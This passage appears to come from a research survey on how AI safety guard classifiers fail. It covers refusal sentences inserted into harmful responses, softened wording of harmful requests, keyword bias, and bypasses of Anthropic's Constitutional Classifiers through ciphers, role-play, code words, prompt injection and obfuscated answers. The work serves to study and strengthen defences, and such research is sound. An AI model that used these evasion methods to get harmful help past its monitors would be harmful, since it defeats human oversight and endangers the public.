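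For WildGuardMix, Rao, Han and colleagues (*WildGuard*, 2024) sent each synthetic prompt to a group of models with an added instruction either to refuse or to comply. GPT-4 then labeled the responses, with instructions to judge harmfulness only for those that did not refuse. The zero in the table may therefore come partly from these labeling instructions.

The count may also miss responses that contain a refusal sentence, because it covers only responses labeled as refusals. Rao and colleagues told their human annotators to count a response that refuses and then answers anyway as compliance. If GPT-4 followed the same rule, some of the 8,341 harmful compliances may begin with a refusal, which would have given WildGuard at least a few examples that contradicted the shortcut. But the labels don't follow the rule consistently. *CourtGuard* (2026) audits WildGuard's labels and describes responses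 marked as refusals that still contain harmful help.

WildGuard had already described a similar problem. An early version of its classifier misjudged answers with caveats or warnings, so the team added 1,167 compliances and 1,167 refusals of these more complicated kinds. The added compliances teach the classifier that a real answer can follow a cautious opening, but most of them answer harmless prompts, so there are few examples in which that answer is harmful.

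### Adding a refusal to a harmful response

For the counterfactual test, Feng and colleagues took 282 harmful responses from WildGuard's test set and 394 from the test set for Aegis2, another training dataset. They inserted a one-sentence refusal into each response and left the prompt and the rest of the response unchanged. They used three refusals based on the most common ones in WildGuardMix: a plain one, one with an apology and one that starts with a greeting. As controls, they used three neutral sentences: a lead-in to the requested information, a remark that the topic involved safety, and a statement of the capital of France.

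Their measure is the detection failure rate:

detection failure rate = harmful responses flagged when unchanged but passed with at least one of the three refusals / all harmful responses

Suppose a guard model flags seven of ten harmful responses. With the plain refusal added, it misses the first and second of those seven. With the apology, it misses the second and third, and with the greeting it still flags all seven. Three of the seven got through at least once, so the detection failure rate is 3/10, or 30%, although the guard missed 43% of the responses it had originally flagged. The rate excludes the three responses it missed from the start, so a guard that flags nothing gets a perfect rate of zero. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of harmful responses the guard normally flags.

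These are the results on WildGuard's test set with the added sentence at the start of the response.

| Guard model | Training data | Harmful responses caught, unchanged | Failure rate, refusals | Failure rate, neutral sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard-7B | WildGuardMix | 67% | 37.7% | 0.7% |
| GuardReasoner-1B | GR-Train | 74% | 21.7% | 5.0% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | GR-Train | 76% | 16.0% | 5.7% |
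| Llama Guard 3 1B | not public | 64% | 18.1% | 4.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | not public | 62% | 6.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B | not public | 77% | 8.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | not public | 81% | 6.0% | 3.9% |
| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2 | 71% | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | Aegis2, with reasoning | 65% | 4.9% | 3.6% |

When refusals were added to harmful responses, WildGuard missed more than half of the ones it had caught before. Adding neutral sentences had almost no effect, so the misses must have come from the meaning of the refusals and not merely from the extra text. For the two guards trained on Aegis2, refusals reduced detection only slightly more than neutral sentences did.

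Guard models can also fail when the refusal comes in the middle or at the end of a response. In those positions, WildGuard's failure rate was 19 to 20% on its own test set. On the Aegis2 test set, its failure rate was between 55% and 59% whether the refusal came at the start, in the middle or at the end. Llama Guard 3 1B was most sensitive to a refusal at the end, where its failure rate on the Aegis2 test set was 39%, compared with 8% at the start. Feng and colleagues report results for neutral sentences only at the start, so some of the effect in the other positions could come from adding any sentence there.

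Smaller models were usually more vulnerable. In the three families tested at two sizes, the smaller model's failure rate was 6 to 7 percentage points higher on average.

More complete refusals also had a stronger effect on WildGuard. Its failure rate was 7.1% with an apology alone, 16.0% with an apology and an unfinished statement of inability, and 37.7% with the full sentence. Feng and colleagues conclude that WildGuard responds to how fully a sentence expresses refusal. Familiar wording seems to matter too, because another complete refusal, which declined to give information or guidance on the topic, produced a failure rate of only 7.1%, the same as the apology alone. That refusal was the most effective of the six tested on GuardReasoner-1B.

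A refusal often flips a guard's harm verdict without changing its refusal label, so many flips must have a cause other than the guard labeling the whole response a refusal and therefore classifying it as harmless. The refusal label changed in only 62% of WildGuard's flips and 19% of Qwen3Guard-8B's. WildGuard outputs its refusal label before its harm label, so the first can influence the second, but this can't account for the flips in which the refusal label stayed the same.

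### Suppressing the parts that carry the shortcut

Feng and colleagues next looked for the attention heads and MLP neurons responsible for the error. They froze the guard's weights and gave each of these components a switch, which assigns it to one of two groups. The guard then runs in two versions, one for each group, with the other group's heads and neurons turned off. Training adjusts the switches to lower

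10 · L(keep) + L(remove) + 10 · (share of components in the "remove" group)

L(keep) is small when the first version reproduces the guard's normal outputs on 150 ordinary examples, half of them refusals. L(remove) is small when the second version reproduces the guard's mistakes on about 300 harmful responses with a refusal added at the start. The last term keeps the second group small. Feng and colleagues calculate it separately for heads and neurons. After training, they permanently set that group's weights to zero, so the repaired guard needs no extra computation.

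They repaired seven guards this way, leaving out the two trained on Aegis2. On WildGuard's test set, the average failure rate with a refusal at the start fell from 16.39% to 3.44%. The repair also worked for positions and datasets that they hadn't used to find the components:

| Test set | Refusal at the start | In the middle | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 16.4% → 3.4% | 7.7% → 2.3% | 12.2% → 2.8% |
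| Aegis2 | 20.4% → 4.1% | 19.7% → 5.2% | 25.3% → 6.3% |
| BeaverTails | 17.0% → 4.0% | 16.8% → 4.2% | 18.3% → 4.3% |

This transfer suggests that the same components partly cause the error wherever the refusal appears. The repair worked least well on GuardReasoner-1B, whose failure rate with the refusal at the start fell only from 21.7% to 11.7% on WildGuard's test set.

The share of components suppressed ranged from 0.7% in Qwen3Guard-8B to 8.6% in WildGuard. WildGuard required suppressing both attention heads and neurons. Suppressing only attention heads left a failure rate of 16.0%. Suppressing only neurons brought the rate to zero, but mainly because it damaged the guard so badly that it caught just 30% of harmful responses.

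The guards' average F1 for ordinary detection on WildGuard's test set barely changed, falling from 75.3 to 75.0. But the share of harmful responses they caught rose from 71.6% to 76.7%, so they must also have flagged more harmless ones. The increase in false positives was concentrated in Llama Guard 3. Its F1 and recall imply that the share of harmless responses it flagged rose from about 6% to 12% for the 1-billion-parameter version and from about 3% to 6% for the larger one.

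Some of the improvement may come from the guards flagging more text overall. Before the repair, neutral sentences produced an average failure rate of 4.2% in these seven guards. If the repair had removed only the refusal shortcut, the rate for refusals should have fallen to about that level, but it fell further, to 3.4%. Testing the neutral sentences again after the repair would help separate the two effects, as would comparing each repaired guard with the original at a lower threshold that gives the same number of false positives.

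The guards could still recognize real refusals. Among the five that report refusals separately, the average share of real refusals recognized fell from 98.9% to 96.9%, while the share of harmful responses that they wrongly relabeled as refusals after at least one of the three sentences fell from 25.3% to 7.7%. The shortcut and the ability to recognize refusals must therefore rely on partly different components.

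### Whether the training data caused the shortcut

The guards trained on the one-sided datasets were more vulnerable than those trained on Aegis2, as Feng and colleagues' explanation predicts. However, a refusal predicts safety in Aegis2 too, and the dataset lacks the examples that would most directly discourage the shortcut. Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025, *AEGIS2.0*) first collected responses from a model that complied with many harmful requests, so refusals were scarce. They then used another model to write 5,200 responses that declined harmful requests, and their rule was to label refusals as safe.

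Aegis2 may still help because its safe responses are more varied. Some offer a different kind of help, explain the possible consequences or steer the conversation elsewhere. A guard that recognizes only stock refusals will miss many of these, so training on them encourages it to learn other signs of a safe response. But they don't teach the guard that a response can refuse and still give harmful help.

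Ghosh and colleagues also trained a guard without the 5,200 added responses. Including them raised F1 from 84.7 to 88.3 on one set of responses and lowered it by about one point on two others. These scores measure ordinary accuracy. Running the refusal test on both guards would show whether the added responses also protect against the shortcut.

The guards differ in more than their training data. The closest comparison is between GuardReasoner-8B and the 8-billion-parameter Nemotron guard, since both were built on Llama 3.1 8B. But GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning and had a second stage of training on examples it sometimes got wrong. Reasoning alone doesn't explain its higher failure rate, because the smaller Nemotron guard also reasons and had the lowest rate of all. Qwen3Guard-8B fits the data explanation poorly. Its developers obtained harmful responses by the method that should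 create the imbalance, yet its failure rate was close to those of the Aegis2 guards. Without counts for its training data, it is unclear whether the data is balanced or something else kept the model from learning the shortcut.

Models can also have this tendency before any guard training. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked 11 general-purpose language models to pick the safer of two responses that were identical except that one began with an apologetic refusal. A perfect judge would call every pair a tie. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, the apologetic version's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 97 percentage points. With Llama 3 8B, the difference was 48 points. Command R favored the version without the apology by 49 points, and the larger Command R model was almost neutral. The effect was much smaller when the two responses came from different models. Guard training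 may therefore strengthen or weaken a tendency that the underlying model already has.

Feng and colleagues did not retrain any guard on rebalanced data, so they showed that the shortcut exists but not that the imbalance caused it. A direct test would train three guards from the same base model. The first would train on WildGuardMix unchanged. The second would train on a version with refusals added to a few thousand of the harmful responses, which would keep the label "harmful". The third would train on a version with neutral sentences added to those responses instead. If only the second guard was no longer misled by refusals, the imbalance would be the likely cause. The training pairs in *HaloGuard 1.0* follow a similar principle for prompts. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) shows that such control is practical, since it compares guards with and without reasoning that share a base model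 and training data.

### What an open-ended search would add

Because Feng and colleagues started from a suspicion about the data, they knew what to change. They kept the harmful content in every response, so the correct label stayed the same and nobody had to relabel the results. An open-ended search that could rewrite the whole response would not guarantee that the original label still applied. Even if it succeeded, it might show only that certain sentences work, without connecting them to refusals or to the training data.

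A fixed list of three refusals also misses failures. Adding three more raised GuardReasoner-1B's failure rate from 21.7% to 28.1%, though WildGuard's hardly changed. A test that uses only refusals also can't show whether other kinds of added text affect a guard. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also tried invented citations and closing offers of further help, and these affected some of their judges, which often preferred the version without them. A search limited to adding one short sentence could try thousands of such additions while leaving the harmful content intact.

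The guards trained on Aegis2 would be the most interesting targets for adversarial search. Feng and colleagues tested them only with refusals typical of WildGuardMix, which these guards may not associate with safety. If guards learn such shortcuts from their training data, the Aegis2 guards may instead be vulnerable to offers of alternative help or warnings about consequences, which are common in Aegis2's safe examples.

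## Guard models that respond to blunt wording

The refusal shortcut affects guard models that read a chatbot's answers. Guard models that read requests can learn a different shortcut, which is to rely on how openly a request states its aim. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, rewrote harmful requests in more and less blunt wording, then compared how often guard models flagged each version and how often a chatbot answered it. When the wording was softer, the guards flagged fewer requests and the chatbot answered more.

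### The same request at three levels

The 647 requests come from three public collections of harmful prompts: Aegis 2.0, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each request has an indirect version that only implies the aim, a direct version that states it plainly and a blunt version that spells it out. One version is the original, and a language model, usually Claude Opus 5, wrote the other two. Only 14 of the originals were indirect, so nearly all the indirect requests are in a language model's style.

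Two language models checked that each rewrite asked for the same thing as the original. They also rated its bluntness from 1 to 10, and neighboring versions had to be at least two points apart. Karne started with 714 requests and dropped 67, including 29 that the rewriting model refused to rewrite. Two people checked 100 of the sets. One judged that the three versions made the same request in 97% of the sets, and the other in all of them. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of the sets, but ranked all three versions in the intended order in only 38% and 33%, compared with 17% by chance. The contrast between indirect and blunt is therefore more reliable than the one between direct and blunt.

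Each guard's threshold was the score at which it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The threshold stayed the same for all three versions. The protected chatbot was Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT, which responded eight times to each version. A request counted as answered if at least one response gave the harmful help.

Gemma answered 340 of the indirect requests, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones. It refused 344 requests in their blunt form but answered them in a softer one. The last column shows how many of those 344 each guard let through.

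| Guard model | Flagged, indirect | Flagged, direct | Flagged, blunt | Let through, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 15% | 77% | 94% | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard | 40% | 89% | 99% | 245 |
| WildGuard | 54% | 88% | 99% | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 59% | 74% | 76% | 153 |

Length doesn't explain the rise, because the direct versions are the shortest and the indirect ones the longest. The figures for gpt-oss-safeguard are less stable than the others because its scores bunch so close to 1 that 17% to 25% of its verdicts changed from run to run. Karne used the majority verdict from three runs.

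### Recall on the requests a chatbot would answer

Ordinary recall counts every harmful request a guard flags equally, including those the chatbot would have refused anyway. Suppose two guards each flag 307 of the 647 indirect requests. The first flags the 307 that Gemma refuses, and the second flags 307 of the 340 that Gemma answers. Both have a recall of 47%, but the first prevents none of Gemma's harmful answers and the second prevents 90% of them.

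The real guards depended more on blunt wording than their overall recall suggests. Among indirect requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of those Gemma refused but only 4% of those Gemma answered. The corresponding figures were 55% and 26% for Qwen3Guard, 63% and 47% for WildGuard, and 63% and 55% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Summary figures can hide this difference. Qwen3Guard's AUC of 0.85 on indirect requests looks respectable, but it missed about three quarters of the ones Gemma answered, which mattered most.

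Tests of whole systems can also hide a guard's failures, because they count the guard's blocks together with the chatbot's own refusals. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted the two separately in *0%, 45%, or 99%*. In one of their tests, the system refused 91 of 100 harmful requests, but the guard blocked none of them.

Within a level, Gemma answers some requests and refuses others, so the guards might catch the refused ones more often because those are more serious. Karne checked this by splitting the indirect requests into eight categories of harm. With the four guards pooled, recall in every category was higher on refused requests than on answered ones, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. Severity can still vary within a category, so comparing the same request at different levels gives better evidence.

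Recall on answered requests depends on both the guard and the chatbot, so developers have to measure it again when they change the chatbot. A second chatbot, Qwen3-32B, answered 482 indirect requests and 27 blunt ones. Each guard let through between 195 and 422 of the 470 requests that Qwen3-32B answered only when they were worded indirectly.

The threshold also matters a lot for some guards. At a 10% false-positive rate, WildGuard let through 39 of Gemma's 344 requests instead of 177, while Llama Guard 3 still let through 272. Setting the 1% threshold on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a different collection of real conversations, made the results worse, and Qwen3Guard let through 330 requests instead of 245.

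### Why combining classifiers helped little

Operators often run several classifiers in the hope that one will catch what another misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the condition for this to work. If two classifiers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the same harmful inputs, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their misses. If each misses 40%, both miss 16% when ρ is 0 and 28% when ρ is 0.5. In their own tests, much of the correlation arose because some harmful behaviors were easier than others to elicit from the chatbot. Accounting for that removed 71% of the association between safeguards other than the guard model.

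Karne tried all 21 pairs of seven classifiers, flagging a request if either member of the pair flagged it. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 108 of the 344 requests but flagged 1.8% of harmless messages. At that false-positive rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through 116. When the false-positive rate was limited to 1%, the pair let through 163, more than the 153 for gpt-oss-safeguard alone. All seven classifiers together let through 184 under the same limit.

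Karne attributes this to the classifiers missing the same kind of request, and 15 of the 21 pairs did miss more requests together than independent errors would predict. But the effect was small, since the best pair would still have let through about 149 requests if the errors had been independent. Most of the shortfall comes from the stricter thresholds that two classifiers need to share a 1% limit. Averaging the two guards' scores worked better for this pair and let through 133, but it did not beat the best single guard for any of the other 20 pairs.

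### Whether an indirect request is a milder one

A guard may be right to let a softened request through if the new wording makes the request milder. To address this, Karne graded Gemma's answers against the original request instead of the softened one. For 297 of the 344 requests (86%), two automatic graders agreed that at least one answer was harmful. Two people who saw only the original requests and the answers were stricter. One judged all 198 answers they reviewed to be harmful, and the other judged 194 of 200 harmful.

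The grades show that Gemma gave harmful help, but not that a guard could have recognized the purpose from the indirect request alone, since a researcher and a criminal might send the same request. Some blunt versions also state a malicious purpose that the indirect versions leave out, and a stated purpose is legitimate evidence of harm. The people who confirmed that the requests matched saw all three versions together, which made the purpose of the indirect one easier to see.

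In *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, Karne and Balaji (2026) asked people to judge instructions to a kitchen robot. Each instruction, such as turning on a stove, came with a reason that implied, stated or announced a harm, such as burning a cat that likes to sit there. The annotators judged single versions without knowing which kind they were reading. They recognized harmful intent in 82% of the instructions that only implied it, but three guard models flagged at most 6% of these.

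However, the annotators also saw harm in 10% of the harmless instructions, while the guards' thresholds allowed far fewer false positives. When Karne and Balaji loosened WildGuard's threshold until it flagged about 10% of harmless robot instructions, the robot completed the task unflagged in only 13% of the runs with implied harm. The robot completed about 95% of these tasks, flagged or not, so WildGuard must have flagged roughly 86% of the instructions, about as many as the annotators did. With Llama Guard 3's threshold loosened in the same way, the robot still completed the task unflagged in 62% of the runs. A strict threshold explains most of WildGuard's apparent failure to detect implied harm, but not Llama Guard 3's.

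### What changes inside the models

Karne also measured a "harm reading" inside Gemma. Subtracting the average activations for 100 harmless prompts from those for 100 harmful ones gives a direction, and the reading is how far a request lies along it, in standard deviations of harmless messages. For the 344 requests, the reading was 3.8 lower for the softer version that Gemma answered than for the blunt version. At every level, the average reading was between 1.2 and 1.5 for answered requests and between 3.1 and 4.9 for refused ones.

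This explains why classifiers that read Gemma's activations did no better than guards that read the text. One of them, Latent Guard, flags requests with a harm reading above about 2.1, a threshold that lies between the two groups. Latent Guard and two classifiers trained on the activations caught only 21 to 24% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that such classifiers depend heavily on particular words. Removing these words reduced their AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10. Chance is 0.5, so the remaining text led the classifiers to rank most harmful prompts below harmless ones.

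The harm reading inside Qwen3Guard also fell with softer wording. To test whether bluntness itself affects the verdict, Karne used half the requests to calculate the average change in Qwen3Guard's activations from indirect to blunt versions. Karne then added this change to the activations for indirect versions of the other half, without changing the text. The table shows the share of answered requests that Qwen3Guard flagged. A full step is the average distance between an indirect version and its blunt one.

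| Direction added | No step | 0.2 of a step | Half a step | Full step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect to blunt, harmful requests | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| Indirect to blunt, harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The direction from harmless requests is the most informative, because it can't contain details of any harmful request. It still raised Qwen3Guard's harm reading by 3.8 standard deviations, so the model represents blunt wording and harm in overlapping ways. But bluntness alone doesn't seem to trigger a flag in ordinary text. Qwen3Guard flagged only 1.4% of 2,000 harmless prompts in their original wording and 0.6% when they were worded indirectly. Bluntness probably leads to a flag when a request already looks somewhat harmful. Adding the same direction to harmless requests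 would test this. The experiment covered one guard and changed eight layers at once, and Karne treats the result as consistent with the shortcut, not as proof of it.

### Keyword bias

Guards may learn to associate bluntness with harm partly from the grammar of their training examples. Tasawong and colleagues ranked the words in WildGuard's training data by how strongly they go with a label:

LMI(w, y) = p(w, y) · ln(p(y | w) / p(y))

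LMI stands for local mutual information, w is a word and y is a label. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful. A word that appears in 10% of prompts, 90% of them harmful, has an LMI of 0.053 for "harmful". A word that appears in only 0.1% of prompts, all of them harmful, has an LMI of 0.0007. The measure therefore favors common words, which have the most influence on training. The five strongest signs of a safe prompt were the question mark, "I", "what", "how" and "can". Safe prompts were typically questions, and harmful ones tended to be commands.

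To see whether guards had learned this pattern, Tasawong and colleagues added up to 100 words typical of safe prompts to 683 harmful ones. Judging by the guards' recall, NemoGuard missed as many as 135 of these prompts, up from about 40 without the added words, and WildGuard missed as many as 20, up from about 5. Random words had less effect. In the opposite test, the guards flagged meaningless lists of words more often when the lists included more words typical of harmful prompts, though a long list of alarming words isn't obviously safe. *When Refusal Looks Safe* points out that adding so many words may change what a prompt means or add real evidence about its label.

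Tasawong and colleagues then tried to correct WildGuard's classifications without retraining it. They shuffled the words of each prompt, which destroys most of the meaning but keeps the keywords, and subtracted a share of the shuffled prompt's score from the original score. At full strength, the correction for words associated with harm raised average precision from 69.2% to 75.0% but lowered recall from 93.6% to 86.3%. Raising the threshold for flagging a prompt produces the same kind of trade-off.

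### Training on every level of bluntness

Karne had more success with retraining. Qwen3Guard was trained further on 450 of the requests and tested on the other 197, of which Gemma had answered 105 in their indirect form. After each training run, the threshold was reset to flag 1% of WildChat messages. XSTest contains harmless prompts with alarming words. The last column gives average recall on 24 other sets of harmful prompts.

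| Training data added | Answered indirect requests caught | False positives, original wording | False positives, indirect wording | False positives, XSTest | Recall on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 44% |
| Harmful originals, ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 46% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 33% |
| Harmful requests at three levels, ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 0.7% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 64% |
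| Harmful and harmless requests at three levels | 89% | 0.8% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 55% |
| Both at three levels, plus hard negatives | 91% | 0.7 or 1.3% | 1.6 or 2.1% | 8.3% | 44% |
| Both at three levels, plus harmless requests with alarming words at three levels | 90% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 6.8% | 53% |
| The same, plus a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 0.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 52% |

Where the table shows two figures, the paper reports both.

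Training on harmful requests in their original wording raised recall from 24% to 42%, but false positives on XSTest also rose, to 13.7%. In the training data, alarming words now appeared almost entirely in harmful examples. Training on the same requests at all three levels raised recall to 98%, but Qwen3Guard then flagged 16.1% of harmless prompts in indirect wording, because all the deliberately indirect examples were harmful. Rewriting harmless prompts to the same three levels reduced those false positives to 1.1%, with recall at 89%.

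The remaining problem was false positives on XSTest. To reduce them, Karne added 1,350 hard negatives from OR-Bench, a collection of safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. XSTest false positives fell by only about one point, and recall on the other test sets dropped from 55% to 44%. On test prompts that use persuasion, recall fell from 36% to 3.5%. Adding the hard negatives without the three-level examples did even more damage, and the guard caught only 4% of answered indirect requests.

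Karne thinks Qwen3Guard learned to treat indirect requests as safe, even harmful ones, because OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect requests close to a harmful subject and are all labelled "safe". The result with alarming words at three levels supports this. That test also added 1,350 harmless examples, but recall on the other test sets fell only from 55% to 53%, and XSTest false positives fell further. Rewriting the OR-Bench prompts themselves at three levels would be a cleaner test, because the two sets of added examples came from different sources.

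Harmless requests with alarming words can't replace ordinary ones in training. When Karne trained Qwen3Guard on them without ordinary harmless prompts, it gave very high scores to 7 to 11% of ordinary messages. The threshold had to rise so far that recall on answered indirect requests fell to 40%.

The 89% recall probably overstates how well the training would work on other people's wording, because the same language model rewrote both the training and test requests. Adding hard negatives left recall on these test requests about the same, at 91%, but recall on the persuasion prompts collapsed, so this test can't detect such a loss.

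With its threshold lowered to give a 2% false-positive rate on WildChat, Qwen3Guard without further training had 53% recall on the other test sets and a 1.6% false-positive rate on XSTest. The version with the penalty, at a threshold giving a 1% false-positive rate on WildChat, had 52% recall and a 4.8% false-positive rate on the same tests, but it caught 88% of the answered indirect requests, compared with 45% for the original.

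Llama Guard 3 responded similarly to the training, but with more side effects. Training on harmful and harmless requests at three levels raised its recall on answered indirect requests from 5% to 91%, but also raised its false positives on XSTest from 1.6% to 29.6%. Adding the alarming words and the penalty reduced those false positives to 13.3%.

Hard negatives had a different limitation in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors. Adding 419 of them nearly eliminated false positives on specially written harmless prompts, but most false positives remained on 872 harmless prompts from outside sources. *HaloGuard 1.0* matches harmful and harmless prompts by language as well as intent. Its training data include both kinds in each of 46 languages, so that a prompt's language doesn't predict its label.

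### Consistency across paraphrases

Another approach is to train a guard to give paraphrases similar scores, which requires no new labels. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, first tested six guard models on paraphrased chatbot responses. At least one paraphrase changed the verdict for less than 1% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated safe, but for 36 to 75% of those it had confidently rated unsafe. The unsafe groups may be small, since the 36% is rounded from 35.71%, which matches 5 out of 14.

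Some of the changed verdicts may also be correct. A small language model both wrote the paraphrases and checked whether they kept the original meaning. It accepted "Prevent any unauthorized access" as a paraphrase of "Don't let anyone in", although the new version is a much more ordinary instruction.

For training, Pinneri and Louizos calculate one target score for each set of paraphrases and penalize the guard for its scores' average distance from that target. The mean is a poor target. Suppose four paraphrases of a harmful response get safety scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.35, so training toward it would make the guard rate the first three as safer. When a few scores are unusually high, as here, they use the 25th percentile on a log-odds scale, which gives about 0.17. When a few are unusually low, they use the 75th percentile.

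Training with this target reduced changed verdicts by 45 to 81%, and it raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by one to three points for five of the six guards. Targets based on the mean or median lowered accuracy. The training transferred only partly to styles it hadn't covered, such as legal jargon and pirate talk. Paraphrasing confidently unsafe responses changed the verdict less often for all six guards, but paraphrasing confidently safe ones changed it more often for three.

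This method takes its target from the guard's own scores, whereas Karne's three-level examples keep the original label. If a guard passes every version of a harmful response, the target is also a passing score, and training reinforces the mistake.

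## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Karne improved a guard model by changing its training examples. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also had to change how much of a conversation its classifiers read. Its Constitutional Classifiers are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. People have spent thousands of hours trying to get past them, and some of the bypasses led to a redesign.

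### Training data from a written policy

Sharma, Tong and colleagues built the first version from a "constitution", a plain-English list of what to block and what to allow (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). For chemical weapons, the blocked content is conversations about obtaining, making or using any Schedule 1 chemical. The permitted content includes harmless chemistry, such as soap and cooking, and subjects outside chemistry. Some of those subjects are harmful, such as bombs and phishing, but they are permitted because this classifier was meant to detect only chemical weapons.

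A language model without safety training wrote requests for the items on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers, and another model filtered out accidental refusals. Sharma and colleagues then had the examples translated, paraphrased and rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, and added harmless text from other sources. The examples generated from the permitted list improved jailbreak detection by more than 40%, probably because they taught the classifiers to separate harmless text more clearly, which allows a lower threshold without more false positives.

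The system has two classifiers, both made from language models. The input classifier reads the user's prompt and also blocks attempts to agree on a code with the model. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops the answer when the score passes a threshold. The main part of its training loss is the usual classification loss, summed over the scores for every token. The label describes the whole answer, so the classifier has to predict from the opening whether the rest will be harmful.

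### Red teaming the prototype

Anthropic tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by red teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. It invited 405 people, and 183 took an active part over two months. Sharma and colleagues estimate that these participants spent 4,720 hours on it (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). The participants received ten questions about weapons and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly every question in a domain. In this program, the strategy had to work on all ten questions. An answer counted if it scored at least half as many points as an unguarded model's answer on a checklist of expected details.

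Sharma and colleagues focused on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In their illustrative model, a person completes a step 95% of the time with full details and 50% of the time with half the details. An attacker who gets full details for 60% of the steps and half for the others averages 77% per step. The chance of completing ten steps is then 7%, compared with 60% for an attacker who gets full details for every step. The model treats the steps as independent, although a real attacker could ask again after a failure.

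None of the participants' 113 reports answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at half the detail, and none answered more than five at full detail. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, and a system that refuses everything would pass any red-team test. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a usable classifier would resist attacks.

The most successful participants mainly exploited the grading. They reworded questions to look harmless, or obtained very long answers that happened to cover many items on the checklist. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, so the classifiers may have correctly let some of them through.

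### The later version and the public challenge

The next version used smaller classifiers, a longer list of permitted content and new thresholds. On about 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, it reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's announcement, describes this increase as not statistically significant. The effect was larger for chemistry, where the classifiers blocked an extra 3.4% of conversations from WildChat. The classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

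In February 2025, Anthropic gave the public a week to try to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants who passed the first question together spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. No one passed all eight during the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, because the second required feeding the model parts of an answer. The successful methods included ciphers, role-play, code words and prompt injection.

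The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and retrained the classifiers on new jailbreaks.

### Answers judged without their questions

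*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports further tests of the two-classifier design and sorts its weaknesses into two classes. In a reconstruction attack, an attacker splits a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces that the model puts together, so the input classifier doesn't block it. In an output obfuscation attack, the model disguises its answer as harmless text, so the output classifier doesn't block it.

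The output classifier was unlikely to detect some of these disguises because it was given only the answer, without the rest of the conversation. An answer full of code names can look like an ordinary recipe without the message that defined them. More training could not fix this because the necessary information was missing from the classifier's input, as it is for classifiers that judge claims by their wording alone.

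Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a related weakness that government testers found, a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges so that the usual detection methods missed them. Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of only patching that exploit.

Disguising a conversation can also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of PhD-level science questions correctly under normal conditions, but 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. Because the loss varied so much, Cunningham and colleagues expected attackers to find bypasses that reduce the model's capability less.

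### Reading the whole exchange

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with an exchange classifier, which first reads the prompt alone and then reads the prompt and answer together as the model writes the answer. They reused their input classifier for this, without any special training. The exchange classifier needed 50% more compute than the old pair because a larger model now read the answers.

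To reduce computing time, Anthropic added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm in the first stage uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, so many false alarms are acceptable there. The table compares the four designs. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions, with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

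| Design | Relative cost | Traffic refused | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 695,000 | 13 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 226,000 | 2 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.036% | 569,000 | 5 |
| Activation probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 198,000 | 1 |

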